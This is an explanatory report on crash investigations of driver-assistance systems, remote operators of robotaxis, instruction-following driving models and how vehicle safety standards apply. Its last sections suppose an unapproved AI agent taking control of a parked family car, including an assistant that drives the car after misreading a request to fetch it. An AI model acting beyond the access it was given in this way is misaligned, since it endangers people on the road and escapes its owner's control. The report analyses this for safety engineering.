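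Neither comma.ai nor Hotz, who stepped back from running the company day to day in 2022, had answered requests for comment by 27 September. NHTSA has not announced a defect finding or a recall. The ten newest investigations in its records, opened between 23 October and 19 November, do not include an engineering analysis of comma.ai's devices, which is unsurprising two months into a preliminary evaluation.

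### Ford's BlueCruise and stopped vehicles

Carmakers' own systems have failed in the same way. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads.

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 miles per hour on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. A car ahead of it changed lanes abruptly to avoid a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The Ford hit the Honda and killed its driver. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E entered a 45-mile-per-hour roadworks zone at about 72. A car ahead swerved, and the Ford hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. Neither Ford recorded any braking or steering by its driver or BlueCruise just before the collision.

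Stopped vehicles are difficult for driver assistance systems to handle at motorway speeds. A car travelling at 75 miles per hour and slowing by 3.5 metres per second every second, which is firm braking but not an emergency stop, needs about 160 metres to halt. The system has to recognise an obstacle from at least that far away, but a car in front may hide it until the last moment. A system that brakes for everything that looks stationary in the distance will sometimes brake when nothing is there, which is also dangerous. NHTSA's separate investigation of BlueCruise identified the false detection of distant stationary objects as a potential problem, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature*.

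The NTSB also found that both Ford drivers had relied too much on the automation. The San Antonio driver was looking at the car's central screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using a phone. Ford's camera should have detected their inattention, but a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer, and it could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

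These crashes closely resemble the ones involving openpilot. In San Antonio, Philadelphia, Missouri and Louisiana, a Level 2 system apparently did not stop for a vehicle ahead, and a driver who was distracted, asleep or allegedly drugged did not step in. Openpilot's design depends on an attentive driver just as much as Ford's does, so pointing out that driver assistance in general has this weakness, though fair, is a poor defence of openpilot.

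### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

NHTSA found a related problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving. It began investigating in October 2024 after four reported crashes in conditions that can obscure a camera's view, such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Tesla had started removing radar from its cars in 2021, so the software relied entirely on cameras. The software was supposed to detect when the cameras' view was poor and warn the driver.

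The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the end of this first stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that, in the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to detect that its view was impaired or did not warn the driver until immediately before the collision. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

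Tesla developed an update to the warning system. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had received it. On 18 March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis.

Another NHTSA investigation concerns traffic violations by Full Self-Driving, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. When it opened the investigation, the agency listed 58 incidents with no deaths, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

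### Factory-fitted does not mean approved

In the United States, Ford and Tesla certify their own cars, and no federal authority tested or approved BlueCruise or Full Self-Driving before sale. It would therefore be wrong to treat those two as the approved systems there and openpilot as the unapproved one.

The NTSB (2026) describes some consequences of having no federal performance standards for these systems. Ford lets drivers using hands-free BlueCruise switch off automatic emergency braking and set the cruise control up to 20 miles per hour above the speed limit. An approval authority might have objected to both.

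Researchers can therefore use the American figures to compare add-on systems with factory-fitted ones, but not unapproved systems with approved ones. The second comparison would require crash and mileage data from a country where an authority examines driver assistance before sale, and similar data for an unapproved system on similar roads.

Ford is responsible for fixing BlueCruise, whereas comma.ai cannot make someone running a modified version of its software install a correction. This is a good reason to expect fewer problems from a factory-fitted system, but it is not evidence that such a system crashes less.

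### What two fatal crashes can show

Two fatal crashes are too few for a reliable estimate of openpilot's risk. Suppose that, with the same cars, drivers and distance, one would expect an average of λ fatal crashes. If crashes happen independently, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k crashes:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

The usual 95% interval contains the values of λ that are reasonably compatible with observing two. At the lower end, there is only a 2.5% chance of two or more crashes. At the upper end, there is only a 2.5% chance of two or fewer:

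1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.24

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ² ÷ 2) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 7.2

The expected number of fatal crashes could therefore be anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2, so openpilot's users may have been very unlucky to have two, or lucky not to have had several more.

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven. Comma.ai's website gives a total of more than 400 million, according to 汽车商业评论, but not how many of them are relevant here. Openpilot was not engaged for all of those miles. Some were probably driven outside the United States, where NHTSA does not count crashes, and some were driven years before the crashes on its list. The table shows how much the rate could vary with the number of relevant miles. The two smaller distances are assumptions for illustration.

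| Relevant miles | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million, the company's whole total | 0.5 | 0.06 to 1.8 |
| 200 million, if openpilot was engaged for half of it | 1.0 | 0.12 to 3.6 |
| 100 million, if half of those miles were also abroad or too early | 2.0 | 0.24 to 7.2 |

NHTSA estimates that all American driving in 2025 resulted in 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. This rate falls within every range, so these figures cannot show whether driving with openpilot is safer or more dangerous than average. The comparison is also rough, because NHTSA's rate counts deaths instead of fatal crashes and includes all kinds of road.

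The number of crashes is also uncertain. If openpilot was engaged in only one of the two fatal crashes, the expected number could be from 0.025 to 5.6. However, NHTSA selected these crashes because they fit one suspected defect. Its list would omit a fatal crash in which openpilot steered off a bend, or a collision that nobody reported.

### Why the factory systems are hard to use as a benchmark

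Comparing openpilot with BlueCruise does not help much. Even if the two systems had driven the same number of miles and each had caused exactly two fatal crashes, their underlying rates could differ by a factor of about 14 in either direction. The NTSB's two BlueCruise cases are also just the ones it chose to investigate, and may not include every fatal crash involving the system.

Comparing fatal crashes per vehicle is even more misleading. NHTSA lists two fatal crashes among about 30,000 comma devices, and its visibility investigation lists one among about 2.4 million Teslas. The rate for comma.ai is therefore about 160 times higher, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But the Tesla investigation covers only crashes in poor visibility, while the comma.ai investigation isn't restricted in this way. People who buy and install a device to steer their car also probably use it a lot,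 while some Tesla owners may hardly use Full Self-Driving.

Carmakers' crash counts are incomplete as well. The NTSB found that Ford's data systems did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, which helps explain why Ford learned of its two fatal crashes so late. It also found that manufacturers differed in how many crashes they reported and where they got their information, so NHTSA's data are "likely not comprehensive".

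Tesla has had similar reporting problems. It reported the fatal crash in the visibility investigation seven months after it happened. NHTSA thinks Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period studied because of limitations in how it stored and labelled its data. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of late crash reports from Tesla (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault.

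A system with good crash detection can therefore look worse than one whose maker seldom hears about crashes. This problem may be greater for openpilot than for factory systems, because a car's manufacturer may not know that the owner has installed a device, and comma.ai may not hear from someone using a fork of its software.

### The unlocked cars in South Korea

The absence of known crashes among South Korea's unlocked Teslas is only slightly reassuring. Suppose each of the 85 cars known to the authorities by May drove 6,000 miles with Full Self-Driving on, for a total of 510,000 miles. If none had an injury crash, that would rule out only rates above about 5.9 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison is 3.77 per million miles for the American cities where it operates, so the unlocked cars could be noticeably worse than human drivers and still have no injury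 crashes over this distance. Zero deaths over the same distance would rule out only death rates more than 500 times the American average.

The police may also have missed some crashes, since an owner who crashed would have had a strong reason to remove the device before anyone saw it.

### Data that would give a better answer

The most useful figure comma.ai could publish is the number of miles driven with openpilot engaged, broken down by country, year, car model, type of road and software version. The company should already have much of this, because its devices upload some driving data unless the owner opts out. The possible rate of fatal crashes varies by a factor of about 120 across the three rows of the table. Exact mileage would reduce this to a factor of 30, which would remain because there are only two crashes to count.

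Reducing the uncertainty further requires more events, and researchers should not wait for more deaths to get them. They could count crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which are much more common. With 50 such crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number would run from about 37 to 66, less than a twofold range. Researchers would also need to know whether openpilot was engaged in each crash, whether it or the factory system controlled the speed, and which fork, if any, was installed.

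Researchers could then compare crash rates in the same cars with openpilot on and off. They would have to compare similar roads, because drivers tend to use lane centring on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. They could also compare openpilot with the factory driver assistance on the same model, which would show more directly whether replacing the factory system had made the car safer.

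The NTSB has recommended federal requirements for recording crash data and for notifying manufacturers automatically after a crash. These would improve the figures for factory systems, but unless they also covered add-on equipment, the records might omit the software that a comma device was running.

A track test could answer part of the question much sooner. Testers could drive the same 2022 RAV4 towards a dummy of a stopped car, first with Toyota's own driver assistance, then with openpilot and then with FrogPilot. They could repeat the test at several speeds, with another car moving out of the way at the last moment. The results would show whether either program was worse than the factory system at the task involved in all five crashes on NHTSA's list, though they would not give an overall crash rate.

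## Whether a remote person or a language model counts as the driver

Investigators have to find out which program was controlling a car before they can judge openpilot's part in a crash. This is harder when commands come from outside the driving software. An employee in a control room can steer a robotaxi or advise it, a passenger can give some experimental systems orders in ordinary language, and an owner could in principle connect a general-purpose AI agent to a car's controls. Authorities need to know who is driving in each case so they know whose competence to check and whom to hold responsible for a mistake.

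### Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote driver steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance, while a remote assistant only gives information or suggestions to the driving system, which goes on driving. If a robotaxi stops behind a parked lorry, for example, an assistant might confirm that the lorry is not about to move and suggest a path round it. The software should follow the path only if the vehicle's sensors show that the way is clear. A remote driver would take over and steer round the lorry while watching video from the vehicle.

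In February and March 2026, seven companies, including the driverless lorry operator Aurora (2026), answered questions about their remote staff from Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. Six of the seven said their remote staff do not drive. Waymo described one exception, a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

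Tesla, by contrast, said its staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour. This lets them move a stuck car without waiting for someone to fetch it.

Three of these rescues have ended in crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In July 2025, a remote operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another operator hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. In both cases, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help. In May 2026, an operator in Houston was recovering a car from a dead-end street when it hit a tree stump hidden on a grassy slope at 2 miles per hour, and nobody was hurt.

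All three speeds were within Tesla's limit. A low limit makes serious injuries less likely, but it does not help an operator see a stump in the grass. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, which is to be expected because the reports cover only crashes. Tesla does not publish how often its operators take control, so nobody outside the company can work out how often remote interventions lead to a crash.

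Researchers also have trouble finding such cases in the federal data. The Houston filing was the first of Tesla's 22 reports to list the operator as remote. IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to record remote operation and remote assistance separately and to define both carefully. Without that change, a crash caused by a remote person's bad steering could look the same in the data as one in which that person had only given advice.

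### What seven companies told the Senate

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) combines the letters with later correspondence. The table shows the main answers. The delay is the time, in milliseconds, a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the remote worker.

| Company | Where staff sit | Driving licence | May staff drive? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
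| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | US | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Yes, as a last resort | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | No, apart from the unused tool | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
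| Zoox | United States | US | No | At worst 333 |

Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 4 metres, so the remote driver sees an out-of-date view of the road. Delay matters little when a stationary car is waiting for advice. The office found no research or federal standard on how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous, and each company has chosen its own limit. Unfortunately, Tesla, the only company whose staff drive cars remotely, gave no figure.

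Every company refused to say how often its cars need help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo's letter does contain enough to work out a ceiling. The company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, and its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. If all 70 worked without a pause, they could give each mile at most:

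70 × 168 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 4,000,000 miles ≈ 10.6 seconds

If each request took 20 seconds, a figure assumed for illustration, staff could handle at most about one every two miles. The real rate is probably much lower, because staff who must answer within seconds have to spend much of their time waiting. Seventy people could not be secretly driving a fleet of over 3,000 cars. But these figures fit both one request every two miles and one every 200 miles, which would suggest very different levels of ability in the software.

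Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The company credits better lane changing and avoidance. Because the total number of interactions is unknown, these percentages show that this problem has shrunk relative to others, but not how much help the cars need overall.

Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss to which remote staff had contributed. Motional answered that it had none. On 17 February Waymo declined to answer, citing commercial confidentiality, although one of its remote assistants had given the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin five weeks earlier. Tesla left the question out of its reply of 26 March, although two of its three remote-driving crashes had already happened. The public learned of the Austin error from federal investigators, and of the Tesla crashes when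 the company stopped redacting its crash reports in May, so voluntary letters are evidently a poor way to find out about such mistakes.

Working conditions vary too. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's do just under seven hours of active work, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes. Waymo randomly tests 45% of its assistants for drugs and alcohol every three months and requires all of them to recertify every six months. In 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against an industry guide to remote assistance, including whether the work was assistance rather than driving. These are sensible precautions, but no federal standard requires them.

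### The wrong answer in Austin

The Austin incident is the clearest investigated case in which a remote assistant's wrong answer contributed to an unsafe act. Waymo's software had correctly stopped the car for the school bus, and the car moved off only after the assistant answered. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered old information, and why the car followed unsafe advice. Licensing is unlikely to explain the advice, because the assistant worked in Novi, Michigan, and Waymo's staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines. Delay is also unlikely to explain it. The car was standing still and waited long enough for another vehicle to pass the bus before the answer came, so a lag of 150 milliseconds would hardly have changed what the assistant saw.

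It is harder to explain why the car followed the advice. All seven companies told Markey that their software would not act on dangerous guidance. This protection should work well when the sensors can detect the danger. Waymo, for instance, published a video in which its car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. In Austin, however, the car requested help because its software could not determine whether the bus's signals were active, so it was poorly equipped to detect that the answer was wrong.

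A company could reduce this risk by treating some wrong answers as more dangerous than others. If the car waits for a school bus that isn't loading children, it loses a minute, but if it passes one that is, it may hit a child. The software could therefore require two assistants to agree before the car passes a possible school bus, but only one to make it wait.

The case also weakens the argument about overseas staff. An ordinary driving test, American or Philippine, examines a person at the wheel of a car and does not measure whether they can interpret an unfamiliar street on a screen within seconds. A test of that skill would be more useful than a rule about where the licence comes from. Markey's office is right that a Philippine licence does not prove knowledge of Texas traffic law, although Waymo says it trains its overseas assistants in local road rules and has staff in the United States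 handle the most complex emergencies.

Security is a separate concern. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes the senator's warning that hostile actors who seized an overseas centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". If the companies describe their systems correctly, an intruder at an assistance centre could not steer the cars, but could still give many of them false answers. Waymo limits each account to the tasks its user is certified for, and Tesla requires a physical security device to log in. These controls would help less if intruders forced legitimate staff to cooperate.

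### German and American rules

Germany has separate legal roles for the two kinds of remote work. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving created a "technical supervisor", who can switch the driving system off or approve a manoeuvre but does not steer. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must stop safely instead. Since December 2025, an ordinance has also allowed remote driving in approved areas for a five-year trial period, with the person at the remote controls counting as the driver.

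American states mostly put responsibility on companies. A Texas law from 2017 treats the owner of an engaged driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences. Under that approach, Waymo, not the assistant in Michigan, is responsible for passing the bus in Austin.

California similarly sends its new police notices to the manufacturer. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that officers have been able to issue them since 1 July 2026. The manufacturer normally has 72 hours to pass a notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The notice must confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged, so it is not obvious what an officer should write if a remote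 person was steering.

California also regulates the staff to some extent. Zoox told Markey that it follows the state's training requirements for its remote workers, and Nuro said that the DMV reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. When a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a remote driver or someone at the scene to move it, the company must report how long it was stopped and what the company tried first. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV previously learned of such cases only from social media and the news. These reports should eventually provide some of the figures that the companies withheld from Markey, at least for the worst failures, but they will not include the many small requests that an assistant answers without anyone having to drive.

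There are almost no federal rules on remote staff. Zoox is a partial exception because the exemption NHTSA gave it for its unusual vehicle has training and reporting conditions that cover its remote workers. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator had asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry and was working on a bill to set standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and connection delays.

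The German approach is clearer when somebody takes the controls, because a person driving from a desk has the same duties as one in the driving seat. The American approach is easier to enforce when software and several employees have all helped a car, because the police do not need to work out who did what. Britain will combine elements of both by licensing the operator of a journey without a user-in-charge.

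### Driving models that take instructions

Passengers can also influence some experimental systems directly by giving instructions in words. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and text and produces driving actions, often with an explanation in words. The network converts the images and text into lists of numbers and has learned from examples how these relate to a suitable path and speed, which the car's controllers then carry out. If a passenger says "turn left at the church", the model has to recognise the church as well as the traffic ahead.

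These models need to be trained to drive. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that they perform well on a popular set of simulated routes. But an instruction can introduce dangers that an ordinary driving system does not have. A car might reverse on command without checking what is behind it, or accelerate towards a yellow light because a passenger is in a hurry.

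Yu and colleagues developed a method called RAISE for building safety cases for such systems, and applied it to SimLingo, a research model that drives with a camera in a simulator. The method starts from a hazard analysis common in the car industry:

1. The analysts list what the system is supposed to do. For SimLingo they found five functions, including interpreting the camera image, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions.
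2. They list ordinary driving situations. There are nine, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking, making a U-turn and reversing.
3. For each situation, they ask what would happen if a function failed, and rate how severe and how likely the result would be and how well someone could control it.
4. They set a safety goal for each of the most serious hazards.
5. They then list safe instructions in the same situations and what should happen when the car follows them.

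The last step is new because traditional hazard analysis considers only what can go wrong. The safety case must claim both that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones, since a car that rejected every instruction would never reach its destination. RAISE provides a reusable argument for each claim, divided by driving situation. The system cannot rely on a list of forbidden phrases, because "Overtake the lorry" may be safe on an otherwise empty road and deadly when a car is coming the other way.

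The method then draws evidence for each of the most detailed claims from the developers' documentation of the system. For SimLingo, the argument applies only to the simulator, which has a single type of sensor and road users that behave randomly, so it does not justify putting the model in a real car.

The method is mainly useful for showing which claims need testing. To support a claim that a system rejects dangerous instructions while overtaking, a developer would have to give it many such instructions and count the mistakes. By the same statistics as for crash-free miles, 300 correct refusals in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. Passengers who argue with the car or make jokes could give it many dangerous instructions in a year, so even a 1% failure rate might be too high.

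Yu and colleagues have also left some of the hardest cases for later work, including ambiguous instructions and deliberately misleading ones. A passenger who says "go, go, go" might mean that the light has changed or that a fight has broken out on the pavement. Until developers can show how their systems handle such instructions, it would be safer to let passengers choose destinations and stops but not manoeuvres.

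### General-purpose agents at the controls

A general-purpose AI agent has usually not been trained or tested as a driver. Researchers have so far mostly tried such agents on a car's touchscreen. *Automotive-ENV* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 185 tasks in a simulated in-car operating system. The agent sees the screen and the car's location, then taps buttons or sends software commands, and the test checks whether the right setting has changed.

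Some tasks are direct, such as turning the fan to maximum. Others require the agent to work out what the person wants, such as switching on the front defroster when a driver says the windscreen has fogged up. The researchers' own agent, ASURADA, combines a model that understands images and text with information about local conditions and driving rules. It succeeded in 65% of tasks, compared with 100% for people.

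None of the tasks Yan and colleagues describe requires steering or braking, so the score doesn't measure how well an agent would drive. Mistakes could still be dangerous, because an agent that fails to clear a fogged windscreen leaves the driver unable to see, and one that opens the wrong menu may distract the driver.

A hobby project by the developer jamesmiles comes closer to a driving test. Several AI models played a simple two-dimensional game in which a car weaves between cones. They saw screenshots and pressed keys for steering, throttle and brake, as a person would. Claude Haiku 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini accelerated and ran over the cones. Claude Opus and Sonnet kept leaving the track. GPT-5.4 was more careful, making many small movements, but it also hit a cone it thought it was steering round.

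The project published no scores and is much too informal to rank the models, so it is most useful for showing why they failed. The models had trouble telling which way the car was pointing, and the car kept moving while they analysed each screenshot. The Claude models did not allow for this movement, whereas GPT-5.4 tended to brake before a long analysis. On a real road, a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour would cover about 42 metres while a model analysed a screenshot for five seconds, 20 times as far as it would travel during Waymo's 250-millisecond delay to the Philippines.

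Newer models may well do better, and an engineer could give one faster controls or let it choose only among safe manoeuvres. But there appears to be no documented case of a general-purpose agent steering and braking a car on a public road. For now, an agent with access to a car is much more likely to set the heating or enter a destination than to drive it.

What a language model has been trained and tested to do therefore matters. SimLingo processes language but is a driving model, and its developers can test it on roads like those it was designed for. An assistant that happens to have access to the steering was not designed for any particular roads. A good score on touchscreen tasks would not change that, even if the same company had made both systems.

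### Who is driving

One answer is that whoever moves the controls is the driver. This works well for Tesla's crash in Houston, where a person steered the car into a stump, and it is the principle behind Germany's remote-driving ordinance. In Austin it makes Waymo's software the driver, which is reasonable but leaves out the person whose answer set the car moving. It would also make a general-purpose agent the driver if the agent moved the controls, which is odd because nobody could fine the agent or take away its licence.

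Another answer is that whoever gave the order is responsible. That would include the assistant in Austin and a passenger who told a car to reverse into someone. But a passenger who tells a taxi driver to hurry is not driving, because the taxi driver can refuse. The argument for blaming the person who gives the order is stronger when the system cannot refuse, or when it depends on that person for a fact it cannot check.

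The law can also name someone as the driver, as Texas does with the owner of the driving system. This gives injured people and the police somebody to pursue, and it encourages companies to train their staff properly. But it works best when there is a company with a permit and records. If someone connected a downloaded agent to their own car, the law might name them as the driver even though they may not know how the agent makes decisions.

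Authorities can decide who counts as the driver differently for different purposes. They can make a company pay for a crash and still require a competence test for each person or program that can affect the car's movements. A test for remote driving would put the operator at the controls, over a connection as slow as the real one. A test for remote assistance would cover the software and the assistant together, including cases where the assistant gives a wrong answer, to see whether the car still stops when it should, such as for a bus.

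## How safety standards treat a driver that nobody approved

A competence test works only if somebody submits the driver for testing. Suppose an AI agent that no one has approved gains control of an empty, parked family car with ordinary driver assistance. The agent drives ten kilometres on public roads, stops at red lights, parks neatly and hits nothing.

Several safety standards might cover this trip. Most of them sort dangers by cause, so it matters how the agent got into the car. The owner may have given it access, an intruder may have sent it, or the carmaker may have introduced it by accident in a software update.

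These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They place duties on carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, but not on a company that develops a general-purpose agent and has no connection with cars.

### ISO 26262 and malfunctions

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when the electrical or electronic systems of a mass-produced road vehicle malfunction, meaning that they fail or behave in ways their designers did not intend. The second edition dates from 2018. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) still cited it in February, when it told the US regulator that many core definitions in the draft UN template match established standards.

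Engineers who follow ISO 26262 consider each malfunction in ordinary driving situations and rate how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation occurs, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. These ratings determine, on a scale from A to D, how rigorously they must develop and test the system. A parked car that moves off by itself could kill a pedestrian, cars are parked near people every day, and nobody is inside to brake. An analyst could easily rate this hazard D, the most demanding level.

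But in the example nothing has broken. The agent requested steering and braking, and the controllers delivered both correctly. An engineer could argue that the car as a whole has malfunctioned, because its designers plainly didn't intend it to drive away empty. The standard's methods don't suit that reading well, because they are designed to find worn-out hardware and development mistakes, and a deliberate command from outside is neither. ISO 26262 requires a company's functional-safety staff to keep in contact with its cybersecurity staff, but leaves the analysis of attacks to the cybersecurity staff.

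The standard may still have limited the danger. Carmakers often cap how sharply driver assistance can steer or brake, in case it malfunctions, and the same caps would limit an agent that sent its commands through the driver-assistance system.

If the maker's update introduced the agent, ISO 26262 applies much more clearly. Suppose the maker meant to let a voice assistant open the windows, and a programming error also gave it access to the steering. That error is a development fault of the kind the standard exists to prevent. The maker should have analysed how the change might affect safety before releasing it.

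### ISO 21448, misuse and abuse

A system can be dangerous without having a fault. An automatic braking system may work as designed yet fail to recognise an overturned lorry because its training data contained none. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, which come from gaps in a system's specification or limits in its performance. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then improve the system or restrict its use. They also test for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of.

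The standard covers foreseeable misuse and communication with remote staff who can influence the vehicle's decisions. It excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, cyberattacks, and deliberate acts that clearly violate a system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse.

An intruder's agent is therefore outside ISO 21448. An owner's agent is harder to classify. An owner might give an AI assistant the password to the car's app so that it can warm the car on cold mornings, then one day ask it to "get the car to the station by eight", and the assistant drives it there. A carmaker could have predicted that people would share passwords with their assistants, so this looks like foreseeable misuse. If an owner deliberately connects an agent to the steering to find out whether it can drive, that is probably feature abuse, even if the trip is the same.

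Carmakers could predict the second owner's behaviour too. Thousands of drivers have fitted devices that steer their cars, and others have unlocked Tesla's software where it was not allowed. But the standard excludes acts that are deliberate and clearly contrary to the intended use, even if carmakers could predict them. It therefore gives carmakers the least guidance about owners who are determined to let an unapproved program drive.

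ISO 21448 could also apply to the maker's update. If the maker wanted its assistant to move the car out of a tight parking space but never specified that it must stay in the car park, the assistant could drive onto the road without any programming error, because the specification was inadequate.

ISO 21448 would also be a sensible standard for judging how well the agent drives if somebody had developed the agent as a driving function. The standard's analysis begins with a description of what the function should do and where, and nobody has written that description for a general-purpose agent.

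Engineers in China would probably reach similar results, because China has national standards on the same subjects as ISO 26262 (functional safety) and ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality). Proposals for the UN guidance document, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, cite these Chinese standards.

### ISO/SAE 21434 and attacks

The intruder's case belongs under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. It covers a vehicle's electronic systems from the first design until they are taken out of use. An analysis of the parked car would go roughly as follows:

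1. The engineers identify what needs protection, in this case the commands that steer, accelerate and brake.
2. They describe the harm that could follow if someone interfered with those commands, such as the car running over a pedestrian.
3. They rate the impact on safety, finances, the car's operation and privacy, from negligible to severe.
4. They identify ways in which an attacker might cause the harm and rate how feasible each one is.
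5. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
6. They decide whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it (for instance through insurance) or accept it.

The impact rating depends on the harm that could occur. A car under an intruder's control could kill someone, so the safety impact is severe even though this trip caused no injury or damage.

An attack's feasibility depends on the effort it takes. An annex to the standard gives one method as an example, in which analysts award points for the time, skill, knowledge of the car, opportunity to reach it and equipment that the attack requires. Harder attacks score more points. The table shows an invented case in which later published research makes the attack much easier.

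| Factor | First estimate | Points | After publication | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months | 17 | Up to a week | 1 |
| Skill | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the car | Restricted | 3 | Restricted | 3 |
| Opportunity | Moderate | 4 | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 34 | | 15 |

A total of 25 or more counts as very low feasibility, and 14 to 19 as medium. In the standard's sample risk table, a severe impact with very low feasibility has a risk value of 2, which a maker might accept. If feasibility is instead rated medium for the same unchanged car, the value is 4, and accepting it is much harder to justify.

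AI that finds weaknesses with little effort could have the same effect as the published research, because it would reduce the time and skill an attacker needs.

Because feasibility ratings go out of date, ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to keep watching for new weaknesses after a car goes on sale. Once the maker learned of the ten-kilometre trip, it would have to investigate, follow its incident plan and correct the weakness.

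Treating the agent as an attacker works less well if the owner invited it. The maker may regard an owner who defeats a control as an attacker, as Tesla effectively did with its region lock. But if the agent used the owner's own password, its commands came from a legitimate account. The standard also assumes that attackers act deliberately, which does not fit well with an assistant that takes the controls because it misunderstood a request to fetch the car.

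The maker's own update would not normally be an attack either, since its signature would be genuine, unless somebody had secretly inserted the agent into the software before release. ISO/SAE 21434 would apply to that intrusion too, because it covers the systems companies use to develop their products.

### UL 4600 and SAE J3016

UL 4600, the guide to safety cases for automated vehicles, reached its third edition in 2023. It requires developers to consider how people might misuse the vehicle, deliberately interfere with it or modify it without permission. This makes it broader than the ISO standards, which cover each of these problems in a separate document or not at all.

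That breadth does not help with an ordinary family car, because nobody has written a safety case for it as an automated vehicle. If the parked car were a robotaxi, its company would have to explain how an outside agent had come to drive it. The company might, for example, have assumed that only its own software could release the parking brake. The trip would prove that assumption false, and the company would need to revise its safety case even though nobody was hurt. The agent's developer could also use UL 4600 to argue that the agent was a safe driver, but the standard cannot compel the developer to do so.

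SAE J3016, which only defines terms, treats a driver as a kind of human user, alongside roles such as the passenger and the dispatcher who sends out a driverless vehicle. A person who drove the car from a distance would be a remote driver. The agent isn't a person, so it cannot be a "driver" in this sense.

The agent might count as an automated driving system, because it performed the whole driving task for ten kilometres. But one trip is weak evidence that it can do so in general. Automation levels also depend on the designers' intentions, and nobody designed this agent to drive. It is probably best described as having performed the driving task without being a feature at any automation level. If the owner sent it on the trip, the owner's role resembles a dispatcher's.

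### The UN rules on misuse, access and changes

Regulation No. 185 and its global template apply to vehicles with automated driving systems at Level 3 or above, so they do not cover the family car, which has only driver assistance. Adding an unapproved agent does not make the car an approved automated vehicle. The UN cybersecurity regulation may still apply to it.

If instead the regulation is in force and the parked car is a robotaxi approved under it, its maker must protect against foreseeable misuse. Inside Global Tech gives the example of disabling the manual controls while the automated system is active. That helps if a passenger grabs the wheel, but it doesn't stop a program that can drive the car without the manual controls.

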